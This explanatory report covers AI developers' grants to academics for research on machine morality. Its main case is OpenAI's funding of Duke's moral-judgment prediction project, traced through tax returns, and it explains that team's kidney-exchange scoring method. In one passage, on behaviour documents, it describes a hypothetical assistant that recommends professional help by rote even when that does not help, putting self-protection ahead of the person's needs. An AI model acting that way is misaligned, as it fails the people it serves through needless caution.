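# AI company grants to academic philosophers on machine morality

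## Why do AI companies pay academics to study morality?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since at least 2022, some of them have paid university researchers to study how AI systems should respond to moral questions, what an assistant such as ChatGPT should promote in people's lives, and how using one affects people's wellbeing. The best-documented case is "Making Moral AI", a Duke University project that OpenAI began funding in July 2022.

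### What people ask an assistant

Suppose a man's mother has weeks to live and keeps asking him whether her new treatment is working. Her doctor has told him that it isn't, and he asks a chatbot whether he should tell her.

A man might ask an AI assistant whether to tell a dying woman the truth about her condition. The assistant could advise him to tell her, because she has a right to know and may have things to settle, or to comfort her, because the truth would only spoil the time she has left. It could suggest that he first find out how much she wants to know. It could set out the considerations and leave the decision to him, or it could decline and send him to a hospice nurse. Each of these answers involves a moral position. Finding out first puts her wishes ahead of his sense of duty, and even declining assumes that a machine should stay out of such matters.

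Requests like this are ordinary. Scientific American's *Should religious thinkers help shape AI?* lists grief, family, medicine, sexuality and belief among the subjects where companies are now deciding how chatbots should respond. A friend who gives the man bad advice harms one family, but a developer's choice affects everyone who asks the chatbot the same question. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that he loses sleep over very small decisions about model behaviour because they probably affect hundreds of millions of people.

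AI companies publish behaviour documents, which state how their models should act. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model, Claude. Both companies train their models to follow these documents, and both admit that the models sometimes fall short of them.

Anthropic and OpenAI take similar but not identical positions on white lies. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to avoid even small lies, such as telling someone you like a present that you dislike. Claude may still leave things unsaid. If a patient wants to discuss a diagnosis without hearing the odds, Claude should gently find out what the patient wants to know. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, Claude should not necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight gives a clarity nobody had at the time.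 OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls for politeness without white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interest, which seems to leave a little more room for harmless ones.

Neither rule settles what the son should say to his mother, because both cover only what the model itself asserts. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's honesty principles apply only to Claude's own assertions, and that whether to help a user deceive someone else falls under avoiding harm and Claude's wider values. Someone still has to work out what those wider values imply in the son's case.

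### Following instructions and having values

Much of the work on an AI assistant goes into getting it to follow instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users in a "chain of command". If a user asks the model to mock him, it should generally do so, because his request outranks a default against abuse. But it should refuse to help him build a bomb, because no user or developer can override the rule against that.

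A ranking of this kind shows whose instruction a model should follow when instructions conflict, but it doesn't help much when a user asks, "Tell me what to do about my mother." To answer that, the model needs something like a view of what matters.

OpenAI has been wary of going far in this direction. In its essay on the Model Spec, the company explains that it does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. OpenAI argues that if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own idea of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. A user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should therefore get it without having to justify the business. But the company also concedes that intelligence alone does not settle trade-offs between values. In mathematics, by contrast, a more capable model can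 often do without detailed rules because there is a right answer to find.

Anthropic leans further towards values. Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating judgment to imposing rules, partly because training a model to follow a narrow rule can affect its behavior more broadly. They give the example of a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. If Claude learned to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help the person, it might start to put protecting itself ahead of meeting the person's needs.

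OpenAI has since moved its wording in the same direction. In October 2026, its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* regrouped its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following the relevant social norms. The change may be small, however. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old.

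Academics were studying moral questions long before AI companies had to decide what a model should care about. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether lying to a dying woman is wrong in itself or only if it does more harm than good. Moral psychologists study how people reach such judgments, what sways them and where they disagree.

The difference between those two lines of work matters for all the research companies have funded. Descriptive claims are about what people judge to be right, while normative claims are about what is right. "Most people think a son should tell his dying mother the truth if she asks" is descriptive, and a good survey could show it to be false. Without "most people think", the claim is normative, and no survey can settle it, because the majority may be wrong.

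It is easy to confuse the descriptive question of what people believe is right with the normative question of what a model ought to do. Sam Altman told an interviewer that he wants ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view". Polls could help measure people's views, but someone would still have to choose the weights, deciding, for example, whether a hospice nurse's opinion about a case should count for more than a teenager's. Someone would also need a reason to think that a model ought to follow the average at all. Both are normative problems. The Duke project, which set out to predict people's moral judgments, starts with the descriptive question.

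### Five ways to obtain academic work

A company that wants help with such questions can get it in several ways, which differ in who picks the topic and who controls the result.

With a **sponsored research grant**, a university accepts money that it must spend on a stated project, usually under a written agreement that fixes the topic, budget and dates. The company gets work on a question it cares about, and regular contact with the researchers, without employing them. The researchers design the studies and normally keep the right to publish, though an agreement may let the sponsor read drafts first. Duke University's public entry for *Making Moral AI* describes the project as a research grant running from July 2022 to June 2026.

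An **unrestricted gift** does not contract the researcher to produce a particular result. The researcher can follow the work wherever it goes and publish without asking. The company gets goodwill, and perhaps a friendly relationship with a laboratory whose students it may want to hire. However, the label alone proves little. OpenAI's tax return for 2023 lists $110,000 to the University of Illinois Foundation for "Inclusive.AI Gifts", the same amount it gave Harvard in a payment listed as a grant for public input on AI. The Illinois payment names a project, so it does not look very unrestricted.

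In a **joint study**, company staff and academics do the research together. The company usually provides something that academics cannot get elsewhere, such as records of real conversations or the ability to alter a model for an experiment. In return it gets outside expertise and a more credible paper. But the academics depend on the company for the data, and their co-authors work for a company with a stake in the findings.

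**Paid advice** is more modest. The philosopher Samuel Elgin described the work in a comment under *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), a list on Daily Nous, a news site for the profession. Elgin gives a model a dilemma, usually a moral one, challenges the weak points in its argument, and reports to the firm on what went well and badly. The adviser can be as harsh as the argument deserves, but the firm decides what to do with the report. Anthropic has also sought advice through discussions with religious leaders and academics, including ethicists, from over fifteen faith and cultural groups, and its announcement mentions no payment.

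A company gains the most from philosophers by hiring them. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, who led the writing of Claude's constitution, are both philosophers on Anthropic's staff, so their views directly influence the product. But employees work on what their employer needs and speak in public with some care. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), for example, Carlsmith tells an audience at Yale Law School that he speaks only for himself, not for Anthropic.

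Some people combine these arrangements. David Kinney was a visiting researcher at Google from October 2023 to December 2024 while holding posts at Yale and then at Washington University in St. Louis. Harvey Lederman, on leave from the University of Texas, announced in 2026 that he was moving to Anthropic to work on alignment and character. He plans to continue teaching at New York University.

### OpenAI's two sources of money

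OpenAI's grants are harder to trace than most because the name covers more than one organisation. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI Inc, which later set up commercial companies under its control. The nonprofit reported paying about $2.6 million in grants in its 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (Form 990), an annual filing for US nonprofits. It also reported that the commercial companies provided more than $15 million in grants and in credits for using OpenAI's models, some of it as research sponsorship.

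OpenAI's nonprofit and commercial sides were never very far apart. The nonprofit had two employees in 2023, and Altman, who signed its return, was paid by a related organisation. But the two sides have different disclosure requirements. A nonprofit must list its larger grants to US organisations on Schedule I of its return, with the recipient, amount and purpose of each. A private company has no such duty, so the public learns of its grants only if the company or the recipient chooses to mention them. For grants to foreign organisations, the nonprofit's public return gives only a region, an amount and the words "AI Research", without naming the recipients.

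Duke says that OpenAI LP, a commercial partnership, made the award for its project. OpenAI's nonprofit also lists Duke among its 2023 grant recipients, with the purpose "Research AI Morality". These are very probably the same project, with the nonprofit paying at least one instalment of the commercial arm's award, but neither entry refers to the other. In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

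### Motives, and which grants count

OpenAI says it works on such questions because people will still need to understand and guide value judgments even when models are much more capable. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic says its reason is that philosophers, clergy, psychologists and others have long worked on what it means to be good, and that their thinking might inform Claude's constitution and training.

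Critics see other motives. Crary's *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026) argues that AI philanthropy launders reputations, chiefly through longtermism, which puts the far future first and so makes present harms look small. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports a charge of "ethics-washing", that companies hire philosophers to show the public that their models are important enough for serious people and that they care about safety.

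This report covers payments that a frontier developer, or a nonprofit attached to one, made for research on how AI should treat moral questions, what assistants should promote, or how they affect users' wellbeing. It includes OpenAI's 2023 Democratic Inputs grants, which funded experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave, although some of that money went to small companies and charities outside any university. It excludes salaries, consulting fees, and OpenAI's gifts for unrelated purposes, such as the $100,000 that helped Khan Academy bring its AI tutor to school districts.

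Foundation grants are also out of scope, even when they fund the same researchers. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* records a grant of $205,147 to the two leaders of the Duke project for work between 2018 and 2020 on using algorithms to improve people's moral judgments. The foundation had no model to sell, though the topic was close to the one OpenAI later funded.

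Many of the recipients are not philosophers by training, because the descriptive half of the subject requires other skills. Finding out what people judge to be right takes experiments and statistics, and building a model that predicts those judgments takes computer science. The Duke project's principal investigator, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, is a professor of practical ethics, while eWeek reported that the co-investigator, Jana Schaich Borg, comes from the university's Social Science Research Institute. An earlier moral AI team at Duke in 2018 and 2019 included one doctoral student in philosophy, several in computer science, one in statistics and an undergraduate studying economics.

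## Which grants have been made, and how large are they?

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit paid about $1.7 million for research on moral questions and for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave. Duke University received $666,666 of it. The total is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI describes each grant in only a few words.

The table below lists these payments and a few others that look related. The amounts for 2022 and 2023 come from the nonprofit's tax returns. The last two rows are programmes that OpenAI announced as a company. OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) announced a consortium of 15 research institutions. Deep Tech at Duke, a technology policy initiative at Duke University, used OpenAI's money to fund projects on how AI could speed up science.

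| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI nonprofit | Duke University | $333,333 | Research Support | OpenAI, 2022 return |
| 2023 | OpenAI nonprofit | Duke University | $333,333 | Research AI Morality | OpenAI, 2023 return |
| 2023 | OpenAI nonprofit | Harvard College | $110,000 | Democratic AI Inputs Grant | OpenAI, 2023 return |
| 2023 | OpenAI nonprofit | University of Illinois Foundation | $110,000 | Inclusive.AI Gifts | OpenAI, 2023 return |
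| 2023 | OpenAI nonprofit | University of Michigan | $110,000 | Democratic AI Processes Grant | OpenAI, 2023 return |
| 2023 | OpenAI nonprofit | University of Washington | $108,000 | Democratic AI Inputs Grant | OpenAI, 2023 return |
| 2023 | OpenAI nonprofit | Energize AI | $106,000 | Democratic AI Inputs Grant | OpenAI, 2023 return |
| 2023 | OpenAI nonprofit | Institute for Meaning Alignment | $104,000 | Democratic Fine-tuning Grant | OpenAI, 2023 return |
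| 2023 | OpenAI nonprofit | AI to Benefit People | $100,000 | Democratic AI Inputs Grant | OpenAI, 2023 return |
| 2023 | OpenAI nonprofit | Unnamed organisations in Europe and East Asia | $288,000 | AI Research | OpenAI, 2023 return |
| 2023 | OpenAI nonprofit | One person in East Asia | $38,046 | Democratic AI Inputs Grant | OpenAI, 2023 return |
| 2023 | OpenAI nonprofit | One person in the US | $106,000 | Research Grants for AI Systems | OpenAI, 2023 return |
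| 2023 | OpenAI nonprofit | New York University | $395,000 | Ethics & Journalism Grant | OpenAI, 2023 return |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 15 institutions, including Duke | $50 million, partly in computing and model access | Research and education with AI | OpenAI |
| 2025 | OpenAI, through Duke | Four Duke research teams | Not stated | AI for metascience | Deep Tech at Duke |

### Duke's two payments

OpenAI's nonprofit made two grants to US organisations in 2022, one to Duke and one of $30,000 to NYX Arts, a San Francisco company, for "Community Engagement on AI Impact". The Duke entry for that year does not mention morality, but the payment was very probably for the Duke project, because the project began that July and the nonprofit sent the university the same amount a year later for research on "AI Morality".

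The Duke payment was large for the nonprofit, making up a quarter of its spending in 2022. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filings, lists about $1.3 million in spending that year and $44,485 in revenue, so it was drawing on savings. In 2021, its grants of every kind had totaled $75,000.

A payment of $333,333 suggests a $1 million award in three instalments. OpenAI's nonprofit seems to pay other large grants this way. It sent the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research charity, $333,333 in 2023 and again in 2024.

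If Duke's award did work like that, one instalment is missing, because the nonprofit listed no payment to Duke in 2024. OpenAI's commercial partnership, which Duke names as the sponsor, may have paid it directly. The nonprofit may also have paid it later, or OpenAI may never have owed a third instalment.

### The grants for public input

The seven US grants for democratic input or fine-tuning (further training that adjusts how a finished model behaves) add up to $748,000. Each was between $100,000 and $110,000, consistent with a programme that offered everyone roughly the same sum. Four universities received a total of $438,000. The other $310,000 went to two charities and to Energize AI, the only recipient on the 2023 list that was not a charity or a university.

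Another $326,046 went abroad, most of it under the vague label "AI Research". Most or all of this money probably belonged to the same programme, because the nonprofit answered a tax form question about how it monitored money spent outside the US by saying that it funds experiments in "setting up a democratic process" for deciding what rules AI should follow. The $106,000 for one person in the US may have belonged to the programme too, since it is exactly the size of Energize AI's grant, but its label doesn't otherwise link it to the programme, and the $1.7 million doesn't include it.

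The nonprofit's largest grant in 2023 was $395,000 to New York University for ethics and journalism, more than Duke received that year. It doesn't belong in the total either, because its label suggests work on the conduct of journalists rather than research on how an AI should respond to a moral question.

Duke's 2023 payment, the seven US grants and the foreign money total about $1.4 million, a little over half of what OpenAI's nonprofit gave away that year. Moral questions and public input were briefly the main thing the nonprofit paid for, though it was tiny.

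### Compared with safety research

The nonprofit's priorities changed in 2024. It made 14 payments totaling $4,927,000 for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's name for the problem of keeping AI systems under control once they are much more capable than the people supervising them. The stated purposes of its other US grants that year did not mention morality, values or public input. Those grants went to things like AI tutoring, small-scale farming and economic opportunity.

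The superalignment money was about three and a half times the $1.4 million from the year before. Harvard received $110,000 for democratic inputs in 2023 and $518,000 for superalignment in 2024, and Michigan received $110,000 and then $272,000. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley each got $950,000 for superalignment, nearly three times Duke's yearly payment of $333,333. Duke's payment was still larger than each of nine of the 14 superalignment payments.

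It isn't obvious how a funder should split its money between keeping models under control and working out what they should value. Technical work on control may cost more because it needs a lot of computing power, which a survey of moral opinions doesn't.

The comparison's largest omission is the $15 million or more in grants and credits that OpenAI's commercial side gave in 2023. If a tenth of that had gone to research on moral questions, it would have exceeded the nonprofit's own spending on them. The comparison also excludes the salaries of OpenAI's staff, who worked on both problems. And a superalignment grant may well have paid for some work on values, since the label doesn't specify the work funded.

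Grants abroad can't have added much to the nonprofit's grant total for 2024. ProPublica puts its total spending that year at $7,775,308, and its grants to US organisations add up to $7,610,333. That leaves about $165,000 for everything else, including salaries and accountants.

### OpenAI's money for universities

In March 2025 OpenAI launched NextGenAI, its largest announced commitment to universities, promising $50 million in research grants, computing and access to its models. The program's stated aims are to speed up research and improve education, and it has little to do with morality. The $50 million is nearly thirty times what OpenAI's nonprofit spent on moral questions and public input in 2022 and 2023.

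An equal split of the $50 million in "funding and tools" would give each of the 15 institutions about $3.3 million, but OpenAI did not announce how much would be cash. Providing access to its models probably costs the company less than it would charge a customer, so the total isn't equivalent to $50 million in grants.

Duke is one of the founding members. According to Duke Today's *Duke Partners With OpenAI, Other Universities To Find Best Uses For AI*, the partnership was meant to forecast the economic benefits of using AI more fully in scientific research. Two Duke professors, David Hoffman and Ronnie Chatterji, led the university's side. Chatterji had also been chief economist at OpenAI, which funded the partnership, since the previous October.

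Duke used some of OpenAI's money for a programme in metascience, the study of how science works and how to improve it. Deep Tech at Duke invited proposals, and its staff chose four projects with a committee of Duke faculty. Chatterji is not among the people Deep Tech at Duke names as taking part. The projects' results must be public. Deep Tech at Duke gives no amounts for the programme or the teams.

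Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who leads the moral AI project, is on one of these teams. The team is building Consilience, a voice-based AI system that listens to researchers from different fields and helps them talk to each other by translating jargon, prompting them to reflect and pointing out connections between their subjects. The team planned to test it in a randomised trial at a university hackathon.

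That work is very different from predicting moral judgments, so it does not count towards the money for moral questions. OpenAI's support for Sinnott-Armstrong's research still extends beyond a single grant, although he is one of six people on the team, which Brinnae Bent leads.

### The OpenAI Foundation since 2025

OpenAI's nonprofit, which became the OpenAI Foundation in 2025, started that year with about $14 million and ended it with a stake in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of Harvard or the Gates Foundation. These figures come from a New York Times report on its 2025 tax return, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

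Almost none of the Foundation's 2025 grant money can have gone to research on machine morality. The New York Times reported that the Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, to more than 200 organisations. According to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, $40.5 million of this went to 208 community organisations across the US as unrestricted grants. That leaves about half a million dollars for everything else, or at most a million if the Times rounded its figure down.

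The sums for 2026 are far larger. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax return, says the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million of it. The $1 billion is more than 500 times what the nonprofit spent on moral questions and public input in 2022 and 2023 combined.

It is hard to tell whether any of the billion will go to such questions. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities include biosecurity and the safety of AI models, and under model safety it mentions independent testing, industry standards and basic research that helps prevent safety problems. A study of how models handle moral dilemmas could fit there, although the Foundation does not mention one. Its 2025 tax return reached the press in December 2026. If the next one takes as long, an itemised list of the 2026 grants won't appear until late 2027.

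OpenAI's grants for research on AI and mental health are separate from all of this.

### Other developers

Before OpenAI's grant to Duke, Facebook (now Meta) made a much larger one. In January 2019 it pledged $7.5 million over five years to help the Technical University of Munich set up an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. That averages $1.5 million a year, or four and a half times one of OpenAI's payments to Duke.

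The Munich gift funded an institute for AI ethics, which can study privacy, fairness, safety and many other problems with how people build and use AI. Most of these are questions about what companies and governments should do. Duke's project has the much narrower aim of getting a machine to predict moral judgments. Counting the whole Munich gift as money for machine morality would overstate the spending on that subject several times over.

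Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are missing from the table because, like OpenAI's commercial side, they don't have to list their grants, so their absence is little evidence of how much they spend. Google often supports academics through unrestricted gifts, which may become public only when a researcher thanks the company in a paper. Adding up these gifts would require reading thousands of papers, and the total would still leave out money spent on unpublished work.

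Some support does not take the form of a grant. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) compared people's moral judgments with those of two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. Qian worked at Google DeepMind, Garcia at the University of Geneva and Palminteri at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. They collected answers to 60 scenarios, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, and asked 230 new participants to rate some of the answers. The participants tended to prefer the models' reasoning on the moral scenarios, but agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written.

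Experiments like this can be very cheap. Participants earned a basic fee plus an average bonus of $1.46 for correctly guessing whether a person or an AI had written each answer. The bonuses came to about $336 for all 230 participants. Most of the cost of such a study is the researchers' time. A company that employs one of the researchers pays part of that cost, and the payment would not appear in any list of grants.

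## What did OpenAI pay Duke University to do?

OpenAI paid Duke to develop algorithms that predict people's moral judgments in medical, legal and business cases where morally relevant features conflict. eWeek quotes this aim from a Duke press release.

A morally relevant feature is anything about a case that people think should count when they decide it. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. One is 30 and drank heavily before she fell ill. The other is 70 and hardly ever drank. Many people think age and drinking should both count, so they have to decide which matters more. An algorithm for moral judgment prediction would predict which patient a given person, or most people, would choose, not which patient should get the kidney.

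According to heise online's *Predicting moral decisions*, the Duke researchers were also comparing the ethics of how China and the United States use AI. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's money paid for that work.

### How the grant became news

The OpenAI nonprofit's 2023 tax return (*Form 990*), which Sam Altman signed on 13 November 2024, lists a payment to Duke University for "Research AI Morality". The technology news site TechCrunch then noticed the payment and reported that it was part of a larger award. By 25 November, The Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, had also covered the story. *OpenAI's funding into AI morality research* (Currier, 2024) quotes the newspaper's description of a "three-year, $1-million grant to Duke professors".

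The grant was more than two years old by then, and both sides had disclosed at least part of it. Duke had announced OpenAI's funding in its press release, and OpenAI's nonprofit had listed the first payment on its 2022 tax return, though without mentioning morality.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who leads the project, told TechCrunch that he would not be able to talk about the research. heise online reported that he was not allowed to discuss his work, which suggests that someone had forbidden it. ForkLog's *OpenAI Backs Research into AI Morality* reported that he declined to comment, which suggests that he chose not to. His reply to TechCrunch is consistent with both.

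The heise online article also describes OpenAI as funding a professorship, probably a misreading of "grant to Duke professors". Duke lists the award as a research grant, and Sinnott-Armstrong already held a named chair in practical ethics before OpenAI was involved.

### Dates and payments

The $1 million reported in the press fits the two payments that the nonprofit reported, if a third was due. Duke University gives a start date of 1 July 2022, so a three-year grant would have ended in mid-2025, as the press reported, but Duke gives an end date of 30 June 2026.

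Duke probably got an extra year to spend the same money. Sponsors often agree to this when hiring or data collection runs late, and the university then changes the end date in its records. OpenAI could also have paid for a fourth year. Either way, the grant period is now over.

An extension wouldn't explain the missing third payment. The nonprofit may have made it in 2025, but ProPublica has its tax returns only through 2024.

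So the full $1 million still rests on press reports.

Even less is public about the grant's terms. In its *Form 990* for 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit says it may ask a recipient to sign a written agreement and report regularly on how it uses the money, depending on the recipient and the type and size of the grant. No agreement with Duke is on the public record, so it isn't clear what the researchers promised to deliver, whether OpenAI could read their drafts, or what, if anything, they had to keep confidential.

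### The researchers and their earlier funders

Sinnott-Armstrong is a philosopher who has served on hospital ethics committees and works with Duke's law school and its researchers in computer science, neuroscience and psychiatry. Jana Schaich Borg, his co-investigator, studies social cognition and empathy. They run the project from Duke's Moral Attitudes and Decisions Lab (MADLAB), which studies what shapes people's moral judgments.

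Their closest collaborator on the subject has been Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who worked with them at Duke. In 2024 the three published *Moral AI and How We Get There*, a book about how to make AI safe and fair and how it might help people make better moral decisions. They don't think technical tools alone can ensure that AI is used ethically. Schaich Borg warns of this in slides for a talk, and refers her audience to the book for what else is needed.

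The team had worked on moral AI for years before OpenAI funded any of it. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence* describes a $200,000 grant for a project that Conitzer led. The project started from the idea that some AI systems choose actions by their consequences alone, while people also care about rights, promises, motives and family roles. The Templeton World Charity Foundation later gave Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong $205,147. If OpenAI did pay $1 million, that was about two and a half times the two earlier grants combined.

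### A moral GPS

The team's best-known idea for using such predictions is a "moral GPS". It would suggest what to do in a hard decision, much as a satnav suggests a route, and leave the person to decide.

Schaich Borg's slides for that talk, *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, describe a model that you would train yourself. You would make a series of moral choices, and the software would work out how you weigh different features. You could then inspect the model, correct it and train it further, which Schaich Borg expects would make it more accurate and show you things about your own views that you hadn't noticed. You would train it while calm and with time to think. Later, when you were angry or in a hurry, the moral GPS could remind you what you would think right when calm and rested, and flag decisions that don't fit. Schaich Borg names OpenAI as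 one of four funders of this work and says moral GPSes are still in development.

Sinnott-Armstrong gave a more detailed example in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, before OpenAI's grant. A hospital committee has an hour to decide ten cases. Its members write down their answers in advance, and a computer predicts from the committee's past choices what it would decide. If the answers and predictions differ on only two cases, the committee can spend the whole hour on those. It may conclude that the computer is wrong and enter a correction to improve the model. Or it may realise that its members overlooked something, or favoured a patient who was a friend or a donor to the hospital. Either way, the committee makes the final decision.

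This is meant to catch mistakes of ignorance, confusion and bias. Sinnott-Armstrong uses "bias" for any influence that you yourself think should not affect your judgment. He wants the computer to predict the judgment you would make without these mistakes. Such a prediction is harder to test than an ordinary one, because researchers can observe what someone chose but not what they would have chosen without the mistakes.

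Ordinary prediction was already difficult. Sinnott-Armstrong described asking people to make 30 to 50 choices between kidney patients, fitting an algorithm to their answers, and testing it on ten new pairs. When the team demonstrated its system at a computer science conference, it did better than chance but worse than the researchers had hoped.

He didn't expect everyone to agree. If people in North Carolina thought a murderer should have lower priority for a kidney and people in California did not, he would let each state try its own rule and learn from the other. But he would find it horrendous if a state refused kidneys to African Americans. His machine would therefore exclude some local views, even if it could predict them accurately.

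### Scoring kidney patients

A moral GPS predicts the judgments of one person or one committee, whereas the team's most fully worked-out method predicts those of a group. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used that method to decide between patients in a kidney exchange. Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer co-wrote the paper, and OpenAI did not fund it. The researchers ran their surveys in 2016 and 2017.

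A kidney exchange helps patients whose willing donor has the wrong blood type or tissue type. If Ann's husband can give a kidney to Bob, and Bob's sister can give one to Ann, the two pairs can swap. With many pairs, there are too many possible swaps for a person to check, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms to search through them.

The basic aim is to arrange as many transplants as possible, but there can be several ways to reach the same number. Suppose Ann has type A blood and her donor has type B, while Bob and Carl both have type B blood and donors with type A. Ann can swap with Bob or with Carl, but not both, so one of the men won't get a kidney. A standard algorithm might pick either man, depending on software details unrelated to medicine or morality. Freedman and colleagues wanted to break such ties using people's moral judgments.

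The researchers first needed to know which features of a patient should count. They asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name four things that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. People named age 80 times as something that ought to count, health problems linked to behaviour such as diet or drug use 53 times, and other health problems 44 times. The researchers kept these three because the next most common answer, having dependents, came up only 18 times. They left out anything that the US exchange already considered, such as medical compatibility.

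This is an imperfect way to find out what people think matters. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. People also listed only what came to mind. Nine thought of criminal records, but the researchers admit that many more might have said yes if asked directly.

Next, the researchers gave each feature two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney, for a total of 8,092 choices. Learning what people value from their choices between cases is called preference elicitation.

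The researchers then turned the choices into a score for each patient. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a match between two players and rates the players from the results. If patient i has the score pᵢ and patient j has the score pⱼ, the probability that someone will choose i over j is:

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Two patients with equal scores should each win half the time. If one patient's score is three times the other's, that patient should win three quarters of the time.

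Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three invented patients, a, b and c, and 100 people judging each pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and beats c 72 times, while b beats c 58 times. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers can set a's score to 1.00. The model then gives b a score of 0.57 and c a score of 0.40. For the first pair, the formula gives:

P(a over b) = 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.57) ≈ 0.64

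This is very close to the 63 people in 100 who chose a. The match isn't exact because the model has to fit three results by adjusting only two scores. A score of about 0.587 for b would give exactly 63, and a score of about 0.389 for c would give exactly 72, but b would then beat c 60 times in 100 instead of the actual 58. The fitted scores therefore miss all three results slightly.

The real survey gave these scores:

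| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | How often people chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
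| 70 | Heavy | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The young heavy drinker and the old light drinker from the start of this section are in the third and fourth rows, if neither has other health problems. The formula gives 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 0.60, so the model predicts that six people in ten would give the kidney to the younger patient.

The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, which means that about 81% of people would choose the first. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean saving the first is four times as important. A tiny moral difference could produce a huge gap in scores if nearly everyone noticed it and agreed on which choice was better.

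Freedman and colleagues also fitted a simpler version in which each feature has the same effect on every patient. Being 70 multiplies a patient's score by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer in remission by 0.29, so age counted most and cancer least. (The paper seems to print these scores in the wrong rows, because the effects don't multiply out as they stand. They do if the scores go in the order of the patients' ID numbers, and the two versions then rank all eight patients identically.)

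### Breaking ties

The last step was to put the scores into the matching algorithm, which now runs twice. The first run finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, without using the scores. The second run picks the solution with the highest total score among those that treat at least that many patients. If Bob is 30, Carl is 70, and both are otherwise healthy and rarely drank, Bob scores 1.000 to Carl's 0.070 and gets the kidney.

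The algorithm saves the larger group of patients, even if the smaller group has higher scores. For example, it would save three low-scoring patients rather than two high-scoring ones. The researchers had never asked anyone to compare groups of different sizes, so they thought it would be wrong to use the scores to choose between them.

They ran the new algorithm 20 times on a simulated exchange over five simulated years. It matched about 62% of pairs, the same as the standard algorithm. But the standard algorithm matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate, while the new one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match, where the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. There were usually enough kidneys for everyone else, so the tie-breaks made little difference to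 them.

The simulated matches barely changed when the researchers replaced the exact scores with evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 0.993, keeping the patients in the same order. Counting how often people chose each patient gives the same order, so it would have worked about as well as the Bradley-Terry model. The model is more useful when each person sees only some of the pairs, because a patient could then be chosen often just by being compared with less popular patients.

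Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their scores in a real kidney exchange. Their survey respondents were paid online workers. They thought a real system would need input from patients, donors and surgeons, expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer, and more than two possible ages for patients.

### From kidneys to law and business

Freedman and colleagues present the kidney method as a hybrid of two older approaches to building moral AI. In the top-down approach, programmers choose a moral theory and the machine applies it to the facts. But philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and a machine that followed the rule "minimise harm" literally might kill everyone, since the dead can't suffer further harm. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples of people's judgments without any theory. It may pick up superficial patterns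 that fail in new situations and be unable to explain why an act is wrong.

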